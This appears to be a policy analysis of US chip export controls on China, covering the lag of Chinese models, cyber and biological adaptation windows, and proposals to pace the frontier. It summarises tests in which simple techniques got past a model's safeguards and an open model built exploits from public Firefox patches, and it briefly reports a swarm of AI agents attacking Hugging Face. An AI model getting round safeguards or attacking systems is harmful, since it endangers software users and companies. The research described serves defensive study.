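Chinese officials object to the controls mainly on principle, and that objection doesn't depend on whether the controls work. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, Beijing repeated its usual position that countries should not politicise or weaponise trade and technology, and warned against disrupting supply chains, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*.

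Business leaders and scholars have come closer to arguing that the controls are futile. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, expected China to get past the restrictions through open-source design and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) attributes China's progress to its own work on model design, data and efficiency. It predicts that American measures against distillation will raise costs in the short term, but then force developers to innovate faster and produce a world with several centres of AI. The essay adds that copying goes both ways, citing the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this only after developers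 found the name in the software's responses.

### Whether compute is the right thing to control

Some critics doubt that compute is a good measure of danger. Hampton notes that small, specialised models may already help people make biological or chemical weapons, and limits on large clusters would not cover these models. Huang argues that chips are too general to treat as weapons, and he said Patel's logic would equally justify restricting electricity. But governments do control some general-purpose goods, as Patel replied, including the equipment for making advanced memory chips.

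### Whether scarcity breeds innovation

The people who run Chinese labs say that a shortage of chips made them more efficient. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company knew it could not simply add computing power, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", according to Fortune (2026). Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, says in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* that Moonshot built its own software system, Mooncake, because it did not have enough chips. Similarly, DeepSeek worked to get around the H800's slow links.

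DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently told investors in 2026 that American companies are worse at controlling costs: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". The Low Down published the quotation in an unofficial translation of a leaked recording, and Liang has not confirmed it.

Minutes of the same meeting, also unconfirmed, contain the best evidence against the idea that scarcity helped overall. According to them, Liang attributed every Chinese disadvantage, in talent, models and applications, to a lack of computing power. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power. Liang said that the largest American models had about ten times as many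 active parameters as China's best, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing power.

Much of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency may come from having trained its model later. At the rate of progress Hampton cites, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 2.5 to 5 over 12 to 18 months. If DeepSeek really got comparable results with a twentieth of the compute, that leaves a still impressive factor of four to eight to be explained by its own ingenuity, copying and imprecise comparison.

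For scarcity to cancel the effect of the controls, it would have to raise efficiency by as much as the controls cut computing power. A laboratory that loses half its chips has to become twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been just to break even. Liang's reported remarks suggest that DeepSeek did not break even. (He was also asking investors for money at the time, so he had reason to stress both his company's efficiency and its need for chips.)

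It is also unclear how scarce the chips were. A Moonshot executive said in November 2025 that American rivals had more high-end chips and that the company had trained Kimi K2 Thinking on older H800s, according to South China Morning Post's *China's Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips*. But Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud, about ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The Next Web recounts that sources told Bloomberg these were H200s, and that Alibaba denied this but did not dispute the number. In the leaked minutes, Liang says DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Efficiency explains less of these companies' success if they were getting more chips than the rules allowed.

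American laboratories can adopt the savings too. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written soon after R1, predicted that they would use DeepSeek's published techniques to build larger models without spending less on compute. If so, they would benefit from DeepSeek's improvements and apply them to far more chips. Some savings transfer poorly, since a company with fast links between its chips gains little from a method for coping with slow ones. Even so, scarcity is unlikely to give Chinese laboratories a lasting advantage in efficiency, because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish much of what they learn while the leading American companies keep most of their methods secret.

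The other half of the claim, that controls make China build its own chips, has more support. Shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, rose 500% on their first day of trading in Shanghai, and shares in its competitor Cambricon had gained 144% in a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). ChinaTalk interprets the minutes as showing that DeepSeek buys Huawei's chips largely to support a domestic industry. Rhodium Group thought that by early 2025 American policymakers had accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside of the controls. It is unclear how much faster China is becoming self-reliant than it would have under its 2014 plan alone.

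### Which premises support the conclusion

In testimony to Congress about DeepSeek, Gregory Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector. But he thought it wrong to conclude that high-performance AI no longer needs large numbers of advanced chips, a claim that critics of the controls often conflate with the first.

There is a similar difference between saying that controls have no effect and saying that they cost more than they are worth. The first claim depends on the unknown lag without controls, but the second does not. As long as Chinese developers would not otherwise have been ahead, the controls cannot have added more than the whole observed lag. A critic can therefore credit the controls with all of it and still argue

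value of the delay caused by controls ≤ value of the whole lag < cost of controls

The argument requires only that followers catch up within months, which limits the benefit of compute controls, and that the controls have large drawbacks. It does not depend on rising efficiency or Chinese ingenuity, though these strengthen it if they shorten the lag.

The harm done by the controls is hard to measure, however. Huang's $50 billion figure is the size of China's AI market, not Nvidia's profit from it, and Beijing would have kept Nvidia out of part of that market anyway. The controls have also caused friction with allies. Rhodium Group describes how Washington pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies from servicing machines already installed in Chinese chip factories. As of early 2025, both had refused. Their companies argued that Chinese engineers would take over the work and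 that foreigners would no longer be able to see what the factories could do.

The lag in months also leaves out part of the benefit of compute controls. Patel pointed out that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand, and the number of copies someone can run depends on how many chips they have. Controls could therefore be worth having even if China matched every American model within weeks.

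The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. Lost sales and quarrels with allies arise when one country restricts its exports, but an agreement that binds both China and the United States would not obviously cause them.

### What this view predicts

If controls are futile, several things should happen over the next few years.

- The lag should stay at a few months, or shrink, as the rules tighten. DeepSeek's reported aim is to cut its own to between three and six months. Officials at BIS expected the opposite, according to Rhodium Group: that China would fall further behind as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread through American data centres. K3's scores in July 2026 count against the officials, unless Moonshot was using Blackwell chips itself. Models trained after November 2026, when BIS restricted rented computing power, will be a better test.
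- Chinese factories should advance beyond 7-nanometre chips and make them in large numbers. Huang predicted the advance but gave no date, so a slow result would not clearly refute him.
- Leading Chinese models should come out first on Huawei's chips and run best there. The leaked minutes say that most of the software problems should be solved within a year, or by about the middle of 2027, and that the main constraint is how many chips Huawei can make.
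- Chinese hardware should win customers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. Patel doubts this, because 7-nanometre chips would have to compete abroad with much newer ones from Nvidia, in places without China's surplus of electricity.

The claim that controls have no effect at all also implies that relaxing them would change nothing. If Washington and Beijing both allowed unrestricted H200 sales and Chinese laboratories then closed the gap faster than before, that would be evidence against the claim, though Huang could still argue that the sales were worth it.

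## The case that the remaining gap shows chip controls working

Defenders of the controls accept that Chinese models have come close to American ones. They attribute this to ordinary technical progress and to chips that the rules did not yet cover, and they think that without the controls Chinese developers would be level with the Americans or ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published about a week after DeepSeek released R1. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang made a similar case the same week. Heim had helped write the standard argument for governing AI through compute.

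### R1 and the falling cost of training

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so on that trend an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two, so a cost of around an eighth of theirs would have been normal. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train.

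Other figures support his guess. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Heim, says that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, while hardware doubled its performance per dollar every two years. Together, over twelve months, these give

2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) ≈ 2.8 × 1.4 ≈ 4

Heim and Huang say that gains in compute efficiency have an "access effect", which lets a small developer reach an existing capability with less compute, and a "performance effect", which lets the owner of a large cluster build more capable models than before. If the performance effect is strong, falling compute requirements are no reason to drop chip controls.

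Amodei also expected successes like R1's to be short-lived. Training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and many companies could afford that. He thought this would "rapidly cease to be true" once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions.

### Chips bought before the rules tightened

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that, according to former officials, the Biden administration understood by December 2022 that such sales defeated the purpose of its rules. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion over the year that this loophole stayed open, though not all of that was for AI chips.

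Because companies keep using chips for years after buying them, Heim and Huang thought the real test of the export controls would come when Chinese companies had to upgrade or enlarge their data centres, especially if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips each. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also wrote in January 2025 that the controls had not yet had a chance "to fully bite".

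The delay is real, but closing the gap sooner might not have prevented V3. Lin and Heim say that DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance. Replacing V3's 2,048 H800s would then have taken roughly 14,000 H20s, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000. V3 would have been harder and more expensive to train, but apparently still possible. (Amodei, Lin and Heim all wanted Washington to ban the H20 too.)

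Amodei also guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips put it within a factor of two or three of the major American companies, so it was not much more constrained than they were. If so, R1 is weaker evidence for either side, because it doesn't show what a developer can do under a severe chip shortage or that the controls were holding DeepSeek back.

### What a shortage of chips affects

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim argues that chip controls affect a whole industry more than any one training run. He compares AI chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many copies or try out many new designs. According to Heim and Huang, AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to run finished models. A Chinese developer can therefore find enough chips for one strong model by leaving fewer for its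 users and experiments.

There is good evidence that Chinese AI companies have had trouble serving users. Moonshot acknowledged in July 2025 that Kimi K2 was painfully slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within three days of launching K3, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. But sudden demand alone can overload a service, and Heim and Huang acknowledge that it had also disrupted AI companies with more compute than DeepSeek.

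### What Chinese developers say about chips

Defenders of chip controls most often quote a remark by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Liang also said that DeepSeek needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign developers to get the same result, and he attributed half of that gap to less efficient use of data. His estimate fits poorly with the idea that scarcity had made DeepSeek unusually efficient.

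Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. He was speaking on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit covered in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Executives there cited the export controls and said that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

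Defenders of chip controls like to quote Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, who said at the summit that the gap might be widening. His reason, as eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported, was that American companies had many unreleased models. He was warning that Chinese open models gave a misleading picture of the race, which is different from claiming that chip controls were widening the gap.

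Brookings attributes Chinese labs' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as to the chip controls. DeepSeek itself has raised about $7.5 billion, despite Liang's earlier remark about funding.

A forecasting group's figures allow a rough comparison of the two causes. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Without that markup, the same money would buy 1.6 times as much compute. If costs fall fourfold a year, this is worth

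12 × log(1.6) / log(4) ≈ 4 months

of ordinary progress. The difference in spending is worth a full year by the same measure. On these numbers the controls matter, but removing them wouldn't put Chinese developers level with American ones. The sum may understate the effect, since Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips.

### Commercial interests

Most of the people making these claims stand to gain from them. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants to sell chips to China, and his remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking makes withholding them look pointless. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* disputes that remark. Axios reported that David Sacks has complained of AI companies "seeking regulatory capture". Former officials may have reputations to protect. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the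 National Security Council under President Biden, is a prominent defender of the controls, and Biden's administration wrote most of them.

The Chinese executives had mixed incentives. One analyst suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). But Zhipu had just gone public, and telling new shareholders that the competition may be pulling away could have hurt its share price.

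These interests don't disprove the claims. Amodei's fourfold rate matches figures from other sources, and Moonshot's customers could see that its service was slow. A speaker's interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how many chips a company has.

### How the forecasts turned out

Defenders made several predictions in 2025 that events have since tested, at least partly.

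| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei: only briefly could several companies make good reasoning models | Wrong so far |
| Amodei: the gap in chips between DeepSeek and American leaders would "grow greatly" | Probably right for DeepSeek, less clear for other labs |
| Amodei: Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon" | Mostly right |
| RAND (Heim): China would probably match American models during 2025 | Wrong, though the gap was small |
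| AI Futures Project: China would stay three to six months behind through 2028 | About right so far |
| AI Futures Project: China would keep about 15% of advanced AI chips through 2027 | Perhaps too high |

According to the leaked DeepSeek minutes, the company had about a twentieth of the computing power of the leading American labs, a far larger gap than the factor of two or three that Amodei had guessed. But in April 2026 Epoch AI thought that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American labs had probably not changed much, and that this was why the capability gap hadn't either. Its estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power excludes smuggled and rented chips, so it doesn't directly contradict the 15% forecast.

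Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese hardware. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, called this "inconceivable" by the standards of October 2022. But a large model isn't necessarily a good one, and in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese practitioners still described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind.

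Defenders of chip controls have been least accurate about how capable Chinese models would be. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis wrote days before K3's launch that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3 still trailed the best American models, but by much less than this suggested. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert found it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead given their advantage in compute, though he still expects them to do so.

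Estimates of the gap vary widely. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire told Froman that China was six to eight months behind and "not falling further behind". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. Even by McGuire's estimate, the gap had not widened as Amodei's argument implied it would.

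### Whether any result could count against this view

Defenders of chip controls tend to attribute Chinese models' successes to leaks in the controls and their failures to the controls themselves. Amodei said that DeepSeek's mixture of older, weaker and possibly smuggled chips showed the controls "actually working and adapting", since otherwise it would have had a full set of H100s. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the staff writer Aqib Zakaria noted that the gap was supposed to grow and had not grown much. He asked whether Chinese labs' use of remote computing power in Malaysia explained this, or whether that explanation was "cope". The Internet Governance Project (2026) complains that the debate has moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

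If the theory that chip controls work fits a narrow gap as well as a wide one, neither gap is evidence for it. A defender of the controls who attributes K3 to leaks can't also count the remaining six-month gap as a success without a separate measure of how much the controls restricted Moonshot.

Heim has a partial answer, because he said before K3 that Chinese models might catch up and that total compute was the better measure. The United States had about ten times as much compute as China, so it could run about ten times as many AI workers. This makes his view easier to test, but the question is no longer whether Chinese models can catch up. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* also treats the effects separately, finding that controls on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed China's chip industry, while controls on chips have not prevented competitive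 models but may make them harder to deploy at scale.

Another reply is that public comparisons miss the best American models. Noahpinion points out that Anthropic finished training Mythos in January 2026 but did not release a preview until April, which hides about three months of the lead. Such delays can explain why the visible gap has not widened, but only if American companies now hold models back longer than they used to, which outsiders can't easily check.

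Some defenders have said what would prove them wrong. Amodei thinks the outcome depends on whether China gets the millions of chips he expects the most powerful AI to need in 2026 or 2027. CSIS says the controls can succeed only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. The AI Futures Project concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came only in the 2030s. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the "real benchmark" will be Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether such hardware can sustain long training runs.

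The November 2026 rule on rented computing power should test chip controls better than R1 or K3 did. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of them estimated Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027 and said capacity inside China could not fill the gap. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. If the controls work as defenders say, Moonshot should slow down more than DeepSeek, which has been preparing to use Huawei's chips.

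American companies' efforts to stop distillation will complicate the comparison. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already overdue in November, and a person familiar with the project attributed the delay partly to those efforts. Chan expects them to affect the final stages of training and the smaller updates between major releases, whereas a shortage of chips should delay the large training runs behind new flagship models. Overseas operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences for services they already provide, so a K4 released in January would show little. If Moonshot trained a model close to the frontier after losing its overseas chips, and had no large hidden supply, defenders of the controls would have trouble blaming another loophole.

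## The case that controls can only buy time to prepare

Some people want to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities even though they expect it to happen whatever governments do about chips. They judge a control by what defenders get done before others catch up. They think a delay of a few months can be useful, but that even a much longer one is worth little if nobody uses it to prepare.

### Adaptation buffers

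Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that controls can only buy time to prepare. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep AI that could help with catastrophic attacks away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees about the danger but thinks an indefinite ban would fail and that enforcing it would become highly invasive.

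A government can monitor the frontier by watching the few developers with the biggest clusters. Containing a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, is much harder because that ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She wrote that a gaming chip can often do what took a world-class cluster a couple of years earlier. Epoch AI put the delay at a year or less in August 2025. She thinks export controls can therefore limit who builds the largest clusters but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

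Toner's alternative is to make the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available:

time to prepare = warning before the capability appears + capability lag

The preparation window is the months between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its arrival in models without safeguards. Governments can lengthen this window by delaying the capability's spread or by getting more warning, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread.

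Heim and Pilz give similar advice in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, based on the falling cost of training. They describe a "critical period" between when a large developer discovers a capability and when groups with less money reproduce it. They want leading developers to use this period to warn governments and to build defensive tools with their stronger models. They also think limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute may sometimes be a rational way to buy time.

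*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, treats adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI systems can do. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. None of these writers wants to drop controls altogether.

If American chip controls delay Chinese developers by about four months, as the rough calculation from the AI Futures Project's figures suggested, they account for more than half of a six- or seven-month window to prepare. That could be a substantial contribution if defenders can do something useful in four months.

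### What four to seven months can buy in cybersecurity

The cyber lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in mid-2026 was down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about four months. The company announced the model in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. By Amodei's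 account, Anthropic was already holding Mythos back in February, so an earlier start could have given defenders up to six months.

Fixing a software flaw takes several steps after someone finds it. Whoever finds a serious flaw customarily gives the software's maker up to 90 days to release a patch before disclosing the flaw publicly, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains. Users then have to install the patch. Companies often test it first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

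If defenders find a flaw on the first day of the window and the maker takes the full 90 days to fix it, users have between one and four months to install the fix before attackers get a comparable model. If defenders find the flaw two months in, the fix could arrive anywhere from two months before attackers get that model to one month after. Many fixes take less than 90 days, but ordinary procedure can quickly use up a window of this size.

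Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and eight more from 21 patches to the core of Windows. Human attackers were already moving fast. Digital Today, citing Google's M-Trends 2026 report, describes attackers using one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in under ten.

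In October Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit the same gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, including security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and no provider's safeguards interrupted its work. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest took 12 hours, and each cost about $1,000. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer.

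The $1,000 covers one more attack by someone who has already set everything up. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including experiments and building a realistic test environment. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome and did not compromise it, though they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better open models.

Anthropic's June results gave about two months' warning before GLM-5.3 came out. That is too short to find every flaw in a browser, but it may be long enough to change how a company releases fixes. Such a change also protects users against flaws nobody has found yet. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. Ament and colleagues think weekly updates might still be too slow, and suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

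Browser makers are unusually well placed to help because they can update hundreds of millions of computers over the internet. Toner's suggestions for cybersecurity include retraining the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI into widely used defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Most of this would probably take longer than seven months, so it would have to start before a dangerous model exists.

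### Why biology needs more warning

Medical countermeasures are slower. The COVID-19 vaccines were developed far faster than any before them, yet Britain did not authorise the Pfizer vaccine until December 2020, almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Making and distributing enough doses took much longer. Yet defenders may have no more time to prepare in biology than in cybersecurity. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks, and that the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

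If a capability spreads six months after it first appears, a response that takes eleven months needs at least five months' warning before the capability appears. Some of that warning has arguably come already. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer before the spread of AI that helps novices make known pathogens had begun, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

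She suggests measures that don't require knowing the pathogen in advance: screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Governments can start on all of these now. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity and offers these measures only as a sketch.

Some harms may have no adequate defence, even with good warning. Heim and Pilz say biotechnology may favour attackers so greatly that having a better model would not help defenders enough. For such cases they want governments to prepare stronger measures in advance, including tighter control of compute, that could substantially delay the spread of capabilities. But specialised biological models may need little compute, so controls on chips could be least effective in the cases where defenders most need a long delay.

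### How the lag limits a pause

The lag also limits how long one country can hold back its own developers without falling behind. The main worry here is that people will lose control of AI systems, a danger Toner explicitly excludes from her argument.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that spending an extra year or two making AI systems safer before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation instead. One provision would require a developer that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its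 own and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The wait would apply to each new model, so the delays would add up. But each would have a limited effect, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, so the two estimates are not independent.

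For Chinese models in general, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months. These figures can be set side by side:

| Wait, delay or lag | Months |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | about 0.5 |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 2–3 |
| Total delay from a 60-day wait, per Gould and Bostock | about 4 |
| General lag of open-weight models, per Epoch AI | about 4 |
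| Cyber lag of open-weight models, per AISI | 4–7 |
| General lag of Chinese models, per ChinaTalk | 6–7 |
| Extra time Amodei hoped for | 12–24 |

A single wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than every measured lag. The accumulated delay of about four months would use up all of the shortest lag and more than half of the longest. A delay of a year or two would be longer than any of them.

Simply subtracting the delay from the lag assumes that Chinese developers would carry on at full speed, and they may not. If L is the American lead in months, D is the delay that Americans impose on themselves, and c is the number of months that Chinese developers lose for each month of American delay, then

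remaining lead = L − (1 − c) × D

With a lead of six and a half months and a delay of four, the United States stays two and a half months ahead if Chinese developers lose no time (c = 0), and four and a half months ahead if they lose half a month for each month of American delay (c = 0.5). Nobody has measured c, but it is probably above zero. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also expect an American slowdown to slow China, because the American models it could learn from or steal would be less capable.

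### What a longer wait would require

Even with c at 0.5, an 18-month delay would need a lead of nine months. To enlarge the lead, Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with stricter export controls, blocks on China's remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights and action against distillation, as quoted in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic has said that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be enough for the extra time Amodei wants, but it is two to four times the present lead, and past tightening has not clearly widened that lead.

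Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect, because the real American advantage is about a ninefold advantage in AI compute. Parrack expects the US to keep that compute advantage during a slowdown and be able to use it for faster research later. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

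It is also unclear when Washington would consider its lead big enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted to widen the lead first and slow down afterwards, and none had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Someone who reasons this way would probably be unwilling to give up even 60 days.

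Slowing the frontier can also leave defenders less time to prepare. If American developers reach a dangerous capability three months late, and followers still reach it when they would have anyway, the public is no safer and defenders have lost three months of access to a model with that capability. Finishing the model and giving it only to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos, avoids this, though it hurts the company. Amodei said that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk" of Anthropic's lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

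### Whether defenders use the time

People often complain that governments and companies waste the time that controls buy. Project Glasswing is a counterexample, and Anthropic says that postponing its next model let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. But most cyberattacks still target known flaws that companies haven't patched, which suggests that many organisations don't use the time they already have. Government attention has also been uneven, as the White House's voluntary framework for checking the cyber risks of new models reportedly covers certain closed models but no open ones.

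The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later, including nonproliferation. People who want to buy time can reply that if the time is being wasted, governments should fund preparation, and that dropping the controls would leave defenders with even less time. This is a fair reply, but controls impose burdens every month whether or not anyone is preparing. A government that keeps controls in place without helping hospitals and power companies prepare gets little benefit from them.

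### Defenders who rely on open models

Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked it in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Open models matter most to defenders outside the small group that gets early access to the best closed models. These defenders may have to wait longer for good tools if controls delay open models for longer.

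Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. His point is persuasive for organisations that are slow to update, but weaker for a company like Hugging Face, which had the staff to use an open model during an attack. Wider early access to closed models would partly answer his objection, although each additional user makes a leak or misuse more likely.

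### If the lag keeps shrinking

AISI's figures show the lag falling for cyber skills, but Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in the first months of 2026.

If the cyber lag fell below three months, it would be shorter than the time software makers usually get to fix a single flaw. Early access would still help with the most urgent repairs, but many fixes would reach users after attackers had a comparable model. Toner also raises the possibility that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no lead time and would have to rely on what they had already built based on forecasts.

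## The case that only a wider international agreement could hold

A slowdown longer than the American lead would work only if Chinese developers slowed down too. Some people therefore see fast diffusion as a reason for more control. If rivals are months behind, one country's rules cannot stop them from building the most dangerous systems, so the rules have to bind them as well.

The most detailed version of this case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If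 the United States and China were the only countries to pause, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes that nearly every country accept the same limits.

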